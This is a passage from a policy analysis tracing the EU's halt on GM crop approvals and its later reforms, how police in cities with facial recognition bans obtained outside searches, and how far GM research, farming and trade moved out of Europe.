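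| January 2003 | Coexistence rules, before any approval for planting | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Sweden | 53 |

In December 2002, Denmark demanded that the halt continue until the EU had a law on liability for environmental damage caused by GM products. Wallström then complained that some governments would "take every chance to move the goal posts". This was only partly fair to Denmark, because liability had been under discussion since 1999, when ministers failed to agree on making it mandatory, according to edie's *EU environment ministers freeze GMO authorisations* (1999). But neither of the June 1999 declarations mentioned coexistence. Italy and France were in all three groups, so unless at least one of them changed its mind, the EU was unlikely to find a majority whatever rules it passed.

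### The rules of 2001 and 2003

The EU replaced its approval law in two stages. The first, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), covered the release of GM organisms into the environment, including the planting of crops, and took effect in October 2002. It limited approvals to ten years, after which companies had to apply again. It also required companies to monitor their products after sale and authorities to inform the public, and it explicitly included the precautionary principle.

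Two regulations followed in September 2003. Regulation 1829/2003, on GM food and animal feed, let a company apply once for both the food safety and the environmental assessment, and gave the scientific work to the new European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). Regulation 1830/2003 covered tracing and labelling. Before 2003, refined products such as soya oil could go unlabelled if no modified DNA was left in them. The new rules based labelling on how food was made, so oil from GM soybeans needed a label even if no laboratory could tell it from ordinary oil. Traders therefore had to keep track of where ingredients came from.

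These rules met the condition that the five governments had set in June 1999. David Byrne, the commissioner for health and consumer safety, said that the labelling and tracing rules addressed consumer choice and not public health, so they were unlikely to persuade governments that thought the crops were dangerous. Under the new system, as under the old one, a committee of government representatives voted first, the Council then had three months to vote, and the Commission had to decide if ministers could not.

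### Bt11 maize and the return of the default power

The halt ended on 19 May 2004, when the Commission approved Bt11 sweet corn despite little agreement among governments. The committee of government representatives and the Council had both failed to reach a decision. Johan Vanhemelrijck, head of the industry association EuropaBio, called the approval "not really a very big" step in Scott's *Euro GM moratorium ends*, and stressed that it covered only food use.

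With this approval, the Commission finally did what the 1990 directive had required. It could now cite the new labelling rules, and it was defending the halt in approvals against an American complaint at the WTO. Both developments came within a year of the approval, so the timing does not show which mattered more.

Tiberghien and Papic found that Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands began to vote for approvals once the new rules were in place, which suggests that their objections had been about labelling. But these three had only 12 of the 87 votes. Ten more countries joined the EU in May 2004, and nearly all of them opposed approvals, with Estonia as the main exception.

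By May 2006 the Commission had approved nine GM products, all without a qualified majority of governments for or against in either the committee or the Council. EFSA's favourable opinions did not break the deadlock, which is why Tiberghien and Papic conclude that scientific proof was not the main issue. The Commission's default power, meant for rare cases, had become the normal way to approve a GM product. Austria, Greece and Italy responded by questioning the whole committee system, which the EU also used for many decisions unrelated to GM crops.

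### From safeguard bans to a legal opt-out

Ministers found it easier to agree about national bans than about the crops themselves. In June 2005 the Commission proposed lifting several national safeguard bans, and the Council voted to keep them by a qualified majority, which then required 232 votes from 25 governments (Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the EU, *Environment Council*, 2005). Opponents of GM crops had never come close to a qualified majority against any single crop, so some governments that did not oppose the crops must have voted to let others refuse them.

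The bans still had a weak legal basis. A government could use the safeguard clause only by claiming that a crop posed a risk. Austria, for example, had to argue that a GM maize was dangerous, when it may simply not have wanted the maize grown there. The EU's scientists generally disagreed with such claims, and the WTO panel found that safeguard bans in six countries lacked a scientific basis.

The 2015 opt-out directive removed this difficulty by letting governments ban cultivation for other reasons, even if they accept that a crop is safe. While a crop's application is pending, a government can ask for the approval to exclude its territory. The company then has 30 days to insist on including that country; otherwise, the approval automatically excludes it. If the company insists, or the crop already has approval, the government can still pass a ban on grounds such as land use, farm policy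 or the effects on the rural economy. The ban must be proportionate and must not contradict the EU's environmental risk assessment.

The 17 countries that opted out in 2015 included all five that had signed the June 1999 declaration. The four regions that joined them were Wallonia in Belgium, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom. They had little to ban, because the only GM crop approved for cultivation was a maize that the EU had cleared before the halt began.

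The end of the moratorium in 2004 therefore mattered for imports but hardly changed what European farmers could plant. Commission approval was often enough for an import, since the customers were mainly feed companies that wanted cheap grain. A company selling seed also needed a government that would let its farmers plant it, and after 2015 most governments could lawfully refuse.

### The law on new genomic techniques

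The EU eventually found a majority for looser rules, but for a different group of plants. Since the 1990s breeders have learned to change a plant's DNA at a chosen place, often without adding DNA from another species. EU law calls these methods new genomic techniques. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with newer methods of inducing mutations still fell under the 2001 directive. The Commission concluded in a 2021 study that the existing law did not suit such plants, partly because laboratories sometimes cannot tell them from conventionally bred ones. It proposed a separate law in July 2023.

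The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants whose changes could also have come about naturally or through conventional breeding, with limits on the size and number of changes. Once an authority has verified that a plant meets the criteria, the law treats it like a conventional plant. Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes, which still need a risk assessment and approval under the GM rules.

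Category 1 plants undergo no risk assessment and only their seed has to be labelled, according to *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs* (2026) by Inf'OGM, a French group critical of GM crops. Governments also cannot ban these plants nationally. The 2025 version of the text let governments opt out of growing category 2 plants, according to ISAAA's *EU Council Agrees Negotiating Mandate for NGTs* (2025).

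The law leaves out the kinds of crop that Europeans fought over in the 1990s. Plants with genes from species they could not breed with, such as Bt11 maize, which has a bacterial gene, remain under the old rules. Plants edited to tolerate a weedkiller or to produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, an exclusion the European Parliament had asked for. Supporters could therefore argue for drought-tolerant maize and low-gluten wheat without defending Monsanto's soybeans again.

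### How the majority was found

A new law needs a majority in the Council, and the Commission cannot pass one if ministers are deadlocked. The voting rules had changed since 1999, and a law now needs the support of at least 55% of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

Spain, Belgium and Hungary each failed to find a majority for a position on new genomic techniques while they chaired the Council's meetings. Poland succeeded on 14 March 2025. Patents had been a major obstacle because small breeders and farmers feared that a few companies would own the new plants. Poland proposed labels for patented seed and what the trade magazine European Biotechnology called a de facto obligation to license it to farmers. Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against the Polish text, and Germany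 and Bulgaria abstained, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts its position on use of new genomic techniques*. Belgium and Greece, which had been hesitant, voted in favour.

IFOAM Organics Europe's *Council reached worrisome position on NGT Proposal*, a statement by the organic farming lobby, attributes the breakthrough to Belgium. But Belgium attached conditions to its support, asking in the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2025) for a complete ban on patenting the plants, labels all the way to the consumer, and a case-by-case risk analysis before any sale. The provisional deal between the Council and the European Parliament in December 2025 contained none of these. The Parliament had also wanted a ban on patents in 2024, but gave it up in return for a code of conduct, a study of the effects of patents and other measures that Inf'OGM considers non-binding.

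Belgium accordingly abstained when the Council formally adopted its position on 21 April 2026. The other 26 governments voted as they had in March 2025, according to the minutes of the Council of the EU (2026). The law passed with the support of 18 countries representing 66.59% of the EU's population, just over the 65% threshold. Greece, which has a little over 2% of the population, could have blocked it by abstaining.

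Inf'OGM describes France's vote as a reversal of a long-standing position, although France had not opposed the text or abstained in 2025. All five governments that declared the suspension in June 1999 voted for the new law. Of the six that voted against it, only Austria was an EU member at the time of the moratorium. Austria argued that dropping risk assessment for category 1 plants broke with the precautionary principle, and that consumers had a right to know what they were buying.

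The European Parliament gave the law its final approval on 17 June 2026. It came into force on 16 July but will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*. Before then, the Commission has to adopt detailed rules for the verification system. It published a call for evidence on these rules on 31 August 2026, with a deadline of 28 September. Until the law applies, gene-edited plants remain under the same GM legislation as Bt11.

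## What the facial recognition bans covered and how police got round them

A city ban on facial recognition usually binds only the city's own staff, whereas the EU's halt on GM approvals covered a whole market. A neighbouring police force, a state agency or a shop can still run a search, and a city officer can ask them for the result. How much a ban prevents therefore depends on how it treats searches run by others.

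### What the laws covered

Drafters had to decide whom the law would bind, whether staff could use results that outsiders had obtained, what exceptions to allow, and who could enforce it. Four cities made quite different choices on the first three points:

| City | Who is bound | Results from outsiders | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco (2019) | City departments | Staff may not request them but may receive unsolicited ones if they log them | Built-in features that nobody uses; federally regulated parts of the airport and port |
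| Pittsburgh (2020) | City agencies, including the police | Allowed from another government's system | Emergency use for up to 90 days |
| Austin (2020) | City staff, and companies on city property | Barred | Imminent danger, with the city manager's approval and a public report |
| Portland, Oregon (2020) | City agencies, and businesses open to the public | City agencies may not direct outsiders to search for them | For businesses: complying with other laws, unlocking devices, face detection on social media |

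The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 107-19* (2019) made it unlawful for any city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition technology or "any information obtained from" it. The district attorney and the sheriff could exempt themselves for an investigation by certifying in writing that they needed a particular tool.

Read literally, the ban also outlawed any city phone that unlocks by recognising its owner's face. In December 2019 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019) allowed departments to keep products with such built-in features if they did not use the features. It also limited both halves of the ban to facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". The city could now argue that the ban does not cover a search on another police force's software. That argument would be weak, because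 the law still has an exception for unsolicited results, which would hardly be needed if outside results were already lawful. The police department did not rely on that argument, and in January 2021 it told officers that the ban covered information from "city or non-city entities".

Proposition E, which San Francisco voters passed in March 2024, may matter more. Under the amended Administrative Code, the chapter containing the ban does not apply to police drones or public safety cameras if the city's separate rules for those devices exempt them. The news site SFist interprets this as allowing police to fly drones with facial recognition.

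Pittsburgh chose a licence rule, under which the council decides whether to approve facial recognition. An August 2020 draft, Pittsburgh City Council's *Ordinance amending and supplementing the Pittsburgh Code of Ordinances* (2020), would also have required approval for using other bodies' results. But the law the council passed in September exempts "databases, programs, and technology regulated, operated, maintained, and published by another government entity". Pittsburgh police used JNET, a Pennsylvania state system that can search driving-licence and prison photos. Court records show that they had used it that June to identify a suspect from a Black Lives Matter protest, according to PublicSource. The law therefore restricted commercial software, which the police had not bought, but let them continue their JNET searches without council approval. Councillor Ricky Burgess called it "a Pinocchio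 bill" but voted for it.

Berkeley has the strictest rule. Its staff may not request or use facial recognition results from any source, and if they receive some by accident they generally have to destroy them and record what happened. EFF compared 17 local bans three years after San Francisco's and found that 12 did not exempt results that another body had obtained while police were investigating a specific crime.

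The laws also differ in how they are enforced. In San Francisco, a person who wants to sue must first give the city written notice and 30 days to correct the violation. If the city does not, anyone affected can ask a court to order it to comply. The city pays the legal costs of people who win, but they get no damages. Oakland lets any person sue and provides damages for people subjected to facial recognition. Minneapolis keeps evidence obtained in breach of its ban out of court, and Brookline disciplines employees who break the rules. Austin City Council's *Resolution No. 20200611-095* (2020) only directs the city manager to bring city policy into line with it, and includes no penalty or right to sue.

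### Why Portland also bound private businesses

Portland's council passed two ordinances in September 2020. One barred the city's agencies from using facial recognition or directing outsiders to use it on their behalf, according to the Tenth Amendment Center, an advocacy group. The other, *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by private entities*, applied from January 2021 to places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants.

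The council wanted people to have a reasonable expectation of anonymity in such places. It also feared that biased software would create barriers to services for Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour. The city could not evaluate the products itself and had no certification scheme to rely on. The ban therefore remains in force until the city adopts a way to regulate the technology, which makes it a directive moratorium in Spivack and Garvie's terms.

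Private use also affects policing, because a business can pass its matches to the police. The Oregon Bankers Association wanted an exception so that banks could give police evidence about robberies. A false match in a shop can also lead to an arrest. Ousmane Bah, a New York teenager, sued Apple after police arrested him for thefts that someone else had committed. According to the lawsuit, officers told Bah that a facial recognition system had probably misidentified him, but Apple denies using one in its stores.

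Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying Portland over the measure, the first time it had lobbied the city. The Portland Business Alliance asked for exemptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers, concert venues and amusement parks. The city gave none of these industries its own exemption, but any business may use the technology where another law requires it. The resulting chapter of city code, *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities*, lets an injured person sue for actual damages or $1,000 per day of violation, whichever is greater. It does not cover private homes or other governments.

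### What police thought they could still do

The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reviewed 17 bans in January 2021 in *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*. Officials in six of the cities (Pittsburgh, Boston, Alameda, Madison, Northampton and Easthampton) said police could still get facial recognition results from others. Madison's police said they could use results from businesses. Easthampton's said they could use results from other police agencies but not from businesses, and Northampton's police chief, Jody Kasper, thought both were allowed. When Alameda's council passed its ban, an assistant city manager told members that the FBI's software could help during a crime spree.

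The ACLU disagreed with Kasper about Northampton. Its lawyer Chad Marlow said that the law bars the city from spending any resources on facial recognition, including staff time, and that "there are no carve-outs in the law". On that reading, an officer could not spend working hours handling another agency's match. So at least one of the six gaps may have come from how police interpreted the law rather than from the law itself.

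The Markup's review shows what officials believed, but not how often officers acted on those beliefs. Officers who think an outside search is lawful have no reason to report it as a violation, which limits what anyone can find out later. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts also pointed out that police may find it hard to tell whether a tip came from facial recognition.

### San Francisco's requests

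The first public dispute in San Francisco began in September 2020, when police circulated a bulletin with a photo of a person suspected of firing a gun and asked other agencies to help identify them. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local agencies, ran the photo through facial recognition and sent back a name. Its director, Mike Sena, told The Markup that the city's ban did not apply to the centre, which ran such a search whenever it received an identification request. San Francisco police said several officers had already recognised the suspect, and that the department would not be able to use such matches in future.

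Some officers had also asked for searches directly. The San Francisco Police Department (2023) reported four requests by two officers. In May 2020, one officer asked an intelligence centre for help with two robberies and an assault on an elderly man. In June 2021, the other asked an intelligence centre for help with a stabbing, then asked the Daly City police six days later. None of the searches produced a match, and another officer later recognised the stabbing suspect from an alert.

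The ban took effect in July 2019, but the department did not hold its first training on the law until September 2020 or send officers written instructions until January 2021. Late training might explain the first officer's requests, but it cannot explain the second officer's, which came five months after the written instructions.

In May 2024 the Washington Post reported that San Francisco police had made at least five requests for outside facial recognition searches, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do*. These are probably the same searches as those in the department's four requests, because one of the four covered two crimes. Police spokesman Evan Sernoffsky admitted that the requests had broken the ban but said the officers had acted without authorisation. Two city bodies had investigated them. Sernoffsky would not say whether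 anyone had been disciplined, and the department itself faced no consequences, SFist reported.

Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney, thinks the practice is wider. He told the Post that San Francisco police send out suspects' photos as an unspoken request for a facial recognition search. Sernoffsky called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Sena's account shows that a bulletin can lead to a facial recognition search, but not that officers send bulletins for that reason.

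In July 2024 the non-profit Secure Justice sued San Francisco. Its leader, Brian Hofer, had helped to draft the city's law. The suit alleges that the police left further searches out of their annual reports, according to the radio station KALW (2024). By then the police had admitted six breaches, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. Hofer said the police had ignored every letter giving them a chance to correct violations.

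The right to sue has since come under attack. 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025) reported on an attempt that October to weaken the law. According to EFF, Supervisor Matt Dorsey said the right to sue was encouraging "baseless but costly lawsuits". EFF defends the right as a way of holding the police to account.

### Austin's searches

Austin police relied more on neighbouring departments. The Post found that police in Leander, a suburb with no ban, had given them the results of at least 13 searches. Austin officers emailed David Wilson, a Leander officer with access to Clearview AI, and he sent back possible matches. One Austin officer replied "That's him! Thank you very much," according to PetaPixel's *Police Are Getting Around Legally Banned Facial Recognition* (2024). Some of the searches led to arrests. Clearview forbids police customers to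 share access to their accounts, but Wilson ran the searches himself and shared only the results.

Austin's resolution already ruled this out by barring the city from using "information obtained from such facial recognition technology" in criminal investigations, whoever runs the search. An officer who needed a search because of imminent danger had to get the city manager's approval, and the city then had to tell the public. After the Post's report, the city said it had been unaware of the complaint and that investigations were under way.

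In February 2026 the council voted unanimously for new oversight of surveillance technology, with a final ordinance due in April, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council passes TRUST Act to create framework* (2026). Staff will have to report on privacy safeguards before the council considers a contract. These reports would help the council judge what the city buys, but the Leander searches did not involve a city contract.

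### Project NOLA

New Orleans no longer had a full ban when its police began receiving live matches. The council had replaced it in 2022 with a law that allowed facial recognition in investigations of certain violent crimes, with trained examiners at a state facility checking the searches. The law also prohibited using the technology as a "surveillance tool", according to Stanley's *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (ACLU, 2026).

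Project NOLA is a non-profit run by Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer. Residents and businesses had installed about 200 of its facial recognition cameras on private property by 2025, and the police also let it put cameras on city property. According to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, when the software found a possible match with someone on its watch list, it sent an alert with the person's name and location to officers who had the group's app. The ACLU called this the first known case of an American police department relying on live facial recognition at scale.

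The Washington Post revealed the arrangement in May 2025. The system had contributed to dozens of arrests since 2023, according to The Marshall Project's summary of the Post's findings in *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025). The people arrested were not told about it, so their lawyers could not challenge the match. In WBHM's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*, Lagarde says he was always open about using facial recognition. Supporters credit the cameras with helping to reduce crime.

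Shortly before the Post published its story, the police said they would suspend the alerts. Police chief Anne Kirkpatrick promised to "get within the boundaries of the ordinance" if the department found it had gone outside them. The council then considered, but did not pass, an ordinance that would have authorised the live system. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) described the proposal that July.

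The suspension was incomplete at best. Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, obtained emails through public records requests showing that officers were still trying to find suspects by sending photos to Lagarde in November 2025. On 5 November Lagarde told a detective that he had "reactivated your account" and that Kirkpatrick had visited his office the day before. Some officers also used stored video to trace what suspects already in custody had done earlier.

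Wollenweber filed a complaint against the officers. The department dismissed it, saying that sending photos to Project NOLA was not a "use" of facial recognition. Wollenweber also says the department never ordered officers to stop. Stanley presumes the practice was still going on in April 2026, which is plausible, but Wollenweber had received no records from after November.

### Which remedy fits which workaround

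Pittsburgh's police could lawfully search the state's system because the law exempted it. Only the council can close a gap like that, and Berkeley's wording is a model for doing so. A rule against using outside results, even unsolicited ones, would also cover San Francisco's bulletins. Under such a rule, police would sometimes have to ignore a correct identification that another agency had already made. The city cannot ban the other agency's search instead, because it has no authority over state or federal agencies.

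A narrow definition of facial recognition can also exclude software that follows people without analysing their faces. Most facial recognition laws do not cover Veritone's Track, for example, which follows people by their body size, hair, clothing and accessories. Oakland's law might cover it, because its definition includes software that logs features of a person's head or body to infer where they are.

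Austin's resolution already prohibited the searches, so clearer wording would not have stopped them. The city needed a way to detect violations and a penalty for them. San Francisco's duty to report breaches brought its requests to light, but the first report came almost three years after the first request. The city's 30-day period for correcting violations suits a missing policy document better than a search, which can't be undone. Excluding the evidence, as Minneapolis does, would remove much of an officer's reason to break the rule. But a judge can exclude a match only if somebody discloses it, so this remedy depends on requiring police to tell defendants about every search.

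Project NOLA moved the cameras and software to a private operator. Portland's ban would cover such cameras in shops and bars but not on private homes, and Austin's rule against companies using the technology on city property would cover another part of the network. A city could also define "use" to include asking a private operator for a match or receiving its alerts, which would remove the excuse New Orleans police gave for dismissing Wollenweber's complaint. New Orleans would also need enforcement, because officers kept sending photos after their department had announced a suspension.

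### How much evasion is known

The known searches are a minimum, because these cases came to light through a report a city required or emails someone obtained, and many other searches could have left no public trace. In Miami, where police used facial recognition to arrest protesters, the arrest reports mentioned only "investigative means". Prosecutors in many places do not have to tell defendants that an algorithm identified them. By 2024, 21 cities and counties and the state of Vermont had bans, according to the Security Industry Association, and the Post's findings concerned only a few of them.

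Even so, the known evasion is small compared with open use elsewhere. The Post counted at least 18 outside searches for San Francisco and Austin together over several years, whereas New York's police commissioner credited facial recognition with 998 arrests in 2018 alone. Dallas police began testing Clearview in May 2024, the month of the Post's report, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Dallas Police Department*. A year later, Milwaukee's police were considering trading 2.5 million jail photos to a software company for search licences worth $24,000. Police in San Francisco or Austin would need to have run many times more undetected searches than known ones to have used the technology as freely as police in New York.

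## Where GM crop research, farming and trade went

Companies that moved GM crop research out of Europe broke no rule, because the halt on approvals applied only to the EU, whereas police who get round a facial recognition ban are breaking or stretching a rule that covers them. The displacement rate measures how far such moves undo a halt. It is the increase in the activity elsewhere divided by the reduction where the halt applies, counting only changes the halt caused. A rate of 0% means nothing has moved, and 100% means the halt has changed only where the activity takes place. For GM crops, the increase and the reduction are rarely both known.

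### The fall in field trials

The halt stopped approvals for sale but not field trials, which national authorities permit separately. But companies need trial data to apply for approval, so they had less reason to run trials while the EU was approving nothing.

Published figures for the fall in trials range from 76% to 87%, but all come from one study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Lheureux and Menrad, who co-wrote the study, analysed the notifications that anyone planning a trial had to submit. Their paper, *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (2004), reports a fall of 76% between 1998 and 2001. The 87% figure comes from a Nature Biotechnology article that GMWatch reposted as *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003). The article gives 254 notifications for 1998, 61 for 2001 and an estimated 33 for 2002,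 and measures the fall from 1998 to 2002.

The third figure, "around 80 per cent", appears in CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* and is probably rounded. Times Higher Education's *Putting GM trials back on the table* (2003) applied it to research projects instead of trials, apparently by mistake. The study's only data on projects came from a survey in which 39% of companies and institutes said they had cancelled at least one in the previous four years, according to the European Commission's *Life Sciences and Biotechnology* (2003).

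The best figure for the fall in field trial notifications is 76%, from 1998 to 2001, the last year with complete data. The estimate for 2002 was too low. The European Commission's *GMO Field Trials in Europe and Worldwide* (2008) counted 56 notifications for that year, about 78% fewer than in 1998. The number of trials under way probably fell more slowly at first, because the average notification covered 2.6 years.

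### Why companies cancelled projects

In the survey, 61% of private companies had cancelled a project, compared with 23% of public institutes. The main reasons overall were legal uncertainty, low public acceptance and an uncertain market. About 22% of respondents named legal uncertainty as the main reason. Public institutes tended to cite a lack of funding and doubts about whether a project was scientifically feasible.

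The halt caused much of the legal uncertainty, but the public had turned against GM food before the halt began. A company that expected no customers might have cancelled its trials even if the EU had kept approving crops. The whole 76% fall therefore can't be attributed to the halt, although Lheureux and Menrad consider it the main cause.

Joyce Tait, who studied biotechnology policy at the University of Edinburgh, thought companies were waiting for the new rules. If so, trials should have recovered after 2004, but they recovered only partly. Trial notifications reached 111 in 2007, but about 30 were in countries that had joined the EU since 2004. The older members had about 80, less than a third of their 1998 total.

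When trials resumed, the crops and countries had also changed. Oilseed rape and sugar beet together made up over a third of notifications between 1991 and 2001 but only about 4% under the 2001 directive, while maize rose from about a quarter to more than half. France had led Europe with more than 500 notifications up to early 2002, but under the new directive it had 73 by the end of 2007, compared with Spain's 162. Few trials remain even in Spain. *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (Guerrero, 2025), a US Department of Agriculture report, lists only three organisations that gave notice of open field trials there in 2025.

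### Whether the trials moved to America

The United States requires a new notification every year, while an average European one lasted 2.6 years. If the trials behind the 193 notifications that Europe lost between 1998 and 2001 had all moved to the United States, they would have added about 500 notifications a year there. But the American total was already near its peak in 1998. It was between 900 and 1,100 a year in the early 2000s, reached 1,141 in 2002 and fell to 867 by 2007.

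This comparison is rough, because a single notification can cover many sites and American companies may have been cutting back for other reasons. But it makes a complete move to the United States unlikely. Many of the lost trials tested how crops grew in European conditions, so they would have had little purpose in the United States. Some may have gone to Asia, Africa or South America, where Lheureux and Menrad say trials were increasing in many countries. They give no counts, so nobody can calculate a displacement rate for field trials from these data.

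### Syngenta and BASF

Company laboratories are easier to track than trials. *Syngenta to end biotech crop research in the UK* (Hirschler, 2004) reported on 1 July 2004 that Syngenta, a Swiss company, would move its GM crop research from Jealott's Hill, west of London, to North Carolina. The site would lose 130 of its 900 jobs. According to Farmers Weekly's *Another blow for plant science*, those losing their jobs were 100 scientists and 30 support staff.

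Friends of the Earth saw Syngenta's plan to move GM research to the US as a result of British opposition to GM food. Syngenta denied that opposition or the difficulty of running trials in Britain was a significant reason. About two-thirds of its biotechnology research was already in North Carolina, and a spokesman told Davies (*Syngenta plans to transfer GM research to the US*) that the company needed to develop crops in the countries where it would sell them. But the main market was in North America partly because Europe had refused to approve GM crops, so opposition could still have had an indirect effect.

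Six weeks before the announcement, the EU had approved Syngenta's Bt11 maize only for import, which gave the company no reason to develop seed for European farmers. Pesticide research continued at Jealott's Hill, and Baker (2026) reports in *Syngenta announces US$130m expansion to UK agricultural research centre* that the company is still investing there.

The German chemical company BASF followed in January 2012, nearly eight years after the halt ended. It moved its plant biotechnology headquarters from Limburgerhof in Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina, and planned to close two smaller sites in Germany and Sweden. In a press release, reposted as GMWatch's *BASF moves GM division out of Europe* (2012), BASF blamed a "lack of acceptance" among consumers, farmers and politicians. The company had spent 13 years getting EU approval for its Amflora potato, which produced industrial starch, and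 DW's *Giving in?* (2012) reported that its German test sites needed constant guarding.

BASF gave enough detail to calculate a displacement rate for jobs. It planned to cut 78 posts and transfer 123 to other sites, leaving 140 fewer in Europe. If all 78 cuts were in Europe, the other 62 posts in that total moved abroad, a displacement rate of about 44% (62 of 140). The remaining 61 transfers stayed in Europe, where BASF was expanding its research in Ghent and Berlin. The same calculation is impossible for Syngenta because the reports do not include the number of jobs it created in North Carolina.

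BASF stopped developing every crop meant only for European farmers, including three starch potatoes, a blight-resistant potato and a wheat resistant to fungal disease. Those projects ended instead of moving. The relocation can therefore count as a good deal of displacement if we measure it by scientists, but almost none if we measure it by crops for Europe.

### GM farming in Europe and the Americas

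Spain has grown GM maize every year since 1998. It had 25,000 hectares in 2002, when the world total was 58.7 million. The Spanish area reached 138,543 hectares in 2013, according to ISAAA's *GM Maize Area in Spain Increases by 20%* (2013), and has since halved. Guerrero expected almost 70,000 hectares in 2025, about 95% of the EU total, with the rest in Portugal, which implies about 74,000 hectares across the EU.

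The world total in 2025 was 216 million hectares, almost 3,000 times as much, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. Most of it is in the Americas. In 2024, the United States had 75.4 million hectares, Brazil 67.9 million, Argentina 23.8 million and Canada 11.7 million, according to Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops*. Together they had about 85% of the world's GM crops.

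Farmers would have planted most of that area even if Europe had not restricted GM crops. European farmers who could not plant GM maize mostly planted ordinary maize, so they did not leave a gap for American farmers to fill. The displacement rate for farming was probably low, but we cannot calculate it without knowing how much GM seed Europeans would have planted.

Spain is a poor guide to that. Its farmers can use only one GM variety, which Guerrero calls obsolete. It protects maize against the corn borer, which is a serious pest mainly in the Ebro valley. Shortages of irrigation water have also reduced Spain's total maize area. Herbicide-tolerant beet and oilseed rape might have attracted many more farmers across northern Europe, but companies were never able to sell them there.

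### Soy for European livestock

Europeans grew few GM crops but kept feeding imported ones to their animals. Imports of the GM soybean approved in 1996 continued throughout the halt. Labelling did not stop these imports either, because EU rules require a label on GM feed but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate it.

*Agricultural Biotechnology Annual* (Henard, Rehder and Williams, 2012) put the EU's needs at 32 million tonnes of soy products a year, nearly all from GM varieties. The amount has changed little since then. In the year to June 2025 the EU's imports came to 34.6 million tonnes, of which 20.1 million were meal and 14.5 million were whole beans (eFeedLink, 2025).

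No exact figure exists for the GM share of the EU's soybean imports today, but it can be estimated from the supplying countries. Brazil and the United States provided about 82% of the soybeans the EU imported between July 2025 and early May 2026, according to DATAGRO (2026). MAFF's *ＧＭ農作物の栽培面積の推移*, a chart from Japan's agriculture ministry, shows that GM varieties cover roughly 90% or more of the soy area in the main producing countries. If shipments have the same GM share as plantings, GM beans from these two countries alone make up about three-quarters of EU soybean imports. The true share could be lower if European buyers pay extra for non-GM beans.

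A displacement rate for feed would make no sense, because consumption inside the EU never fell.

### American maize exports

Maize exports suffered much more than soy because the United States was growing several GM maize varieties that the EU had not approved. GM and ordinary grain were mixed together, so almost any bulk shipment could contain an unapproved variety. According to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology, the United States had been selling about $300 million of maize a year to Europe, roughly 4% of its maize exports. From 1997 it largely stopped shipping bulk maize there.

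Spain and Portugal had together bought about 1.75 million tons of American maize a year. In the 1998–99 season Portugal stopped buying it altogether, and Spain's purchases fell by more than nine-tenths. By 2004 the EU's share of American maize exports was below 0.1%. The trade began to collapse before the EU stopped approving GM varieties in October 1998, but the halt prolonged the problem because varieties that American farmers were already growing remained unapproved.

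Europe continued to import American maize gluten, a by-product used in feed, and took more than 54% of US exports in 2004. But in March 2005 Syngenta admitted that it had accidentally distributed small amounts of an unapproved maize, Bt10, over four years. The Commission suspended maize imports, including gluten, until a test for Bt10 became available that May.

The export figures measure the lost sales to Europe well, but they do not show whether American farmers grew less GM maize as a result. They probably did not, since Europe had bought only a small share of their exports and they had other customers, including Asia, which took 54% of exports in 2004. The maize that Europe refused was probably sold elsewhere, which would put the displacement rate near 100%, but the data do not trace those sales.

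### Effects on other countries' decisions

A halt can also reduce an activity outside its borders, which makes the displacement rate negative. The EU had no power over what American soybean growers planted, but the growers were reluctant to introduce GM varieties that the EU had not approved, because Europe still bought 11.7% of their soybean exports in 2004.

The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued in *Starved for Science* (2008) that Europe's example had kept GM crops from African farmers who could have benefited from them. He said European influence came through aid, technical advice, campaign groups and cultural ties as well as trade. African governments that exported food to Europe also had reason to fear losing customers if their farmers grew GM crops, even if they thought the crops were safe.

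Several African governments also gave their own reasons for refusing American food aid that contained GM maize during the southern African food crisis of 2002. The European Commission listed their concerns as health, the environment, intellectual property, and the spread of modified genes into local maize, which could harm regional and international trade. The Commission was not a neutral source, because the United States was threatening to challenge its policy at the WTO. Still, Malawi, Zimbabwe and Mozambique agreed to accept the grain if it was milled first. Milling prevents farmers from planting GM maize but does not make it safer to eat, so these three governments seem to have worried most about the spread of modified genes. They may have wanted to protect local crops, exports, or both. Zambia continued to refuse the grain.

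Paarlberg is probably right that Europe mattered, but the food aid dispute does not show how much. European influence did not stop adoption permanently. A record 31 countries grew GM crops in 2024, according to figures quoted in HumanProgress' *The Global Proliferation of GM Crops*, and several African countries are now launching GM maize. To estimate Europe's effect, we would need to know when these countries would have approved GM crops without European influence.

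### Calculating the net global reduction

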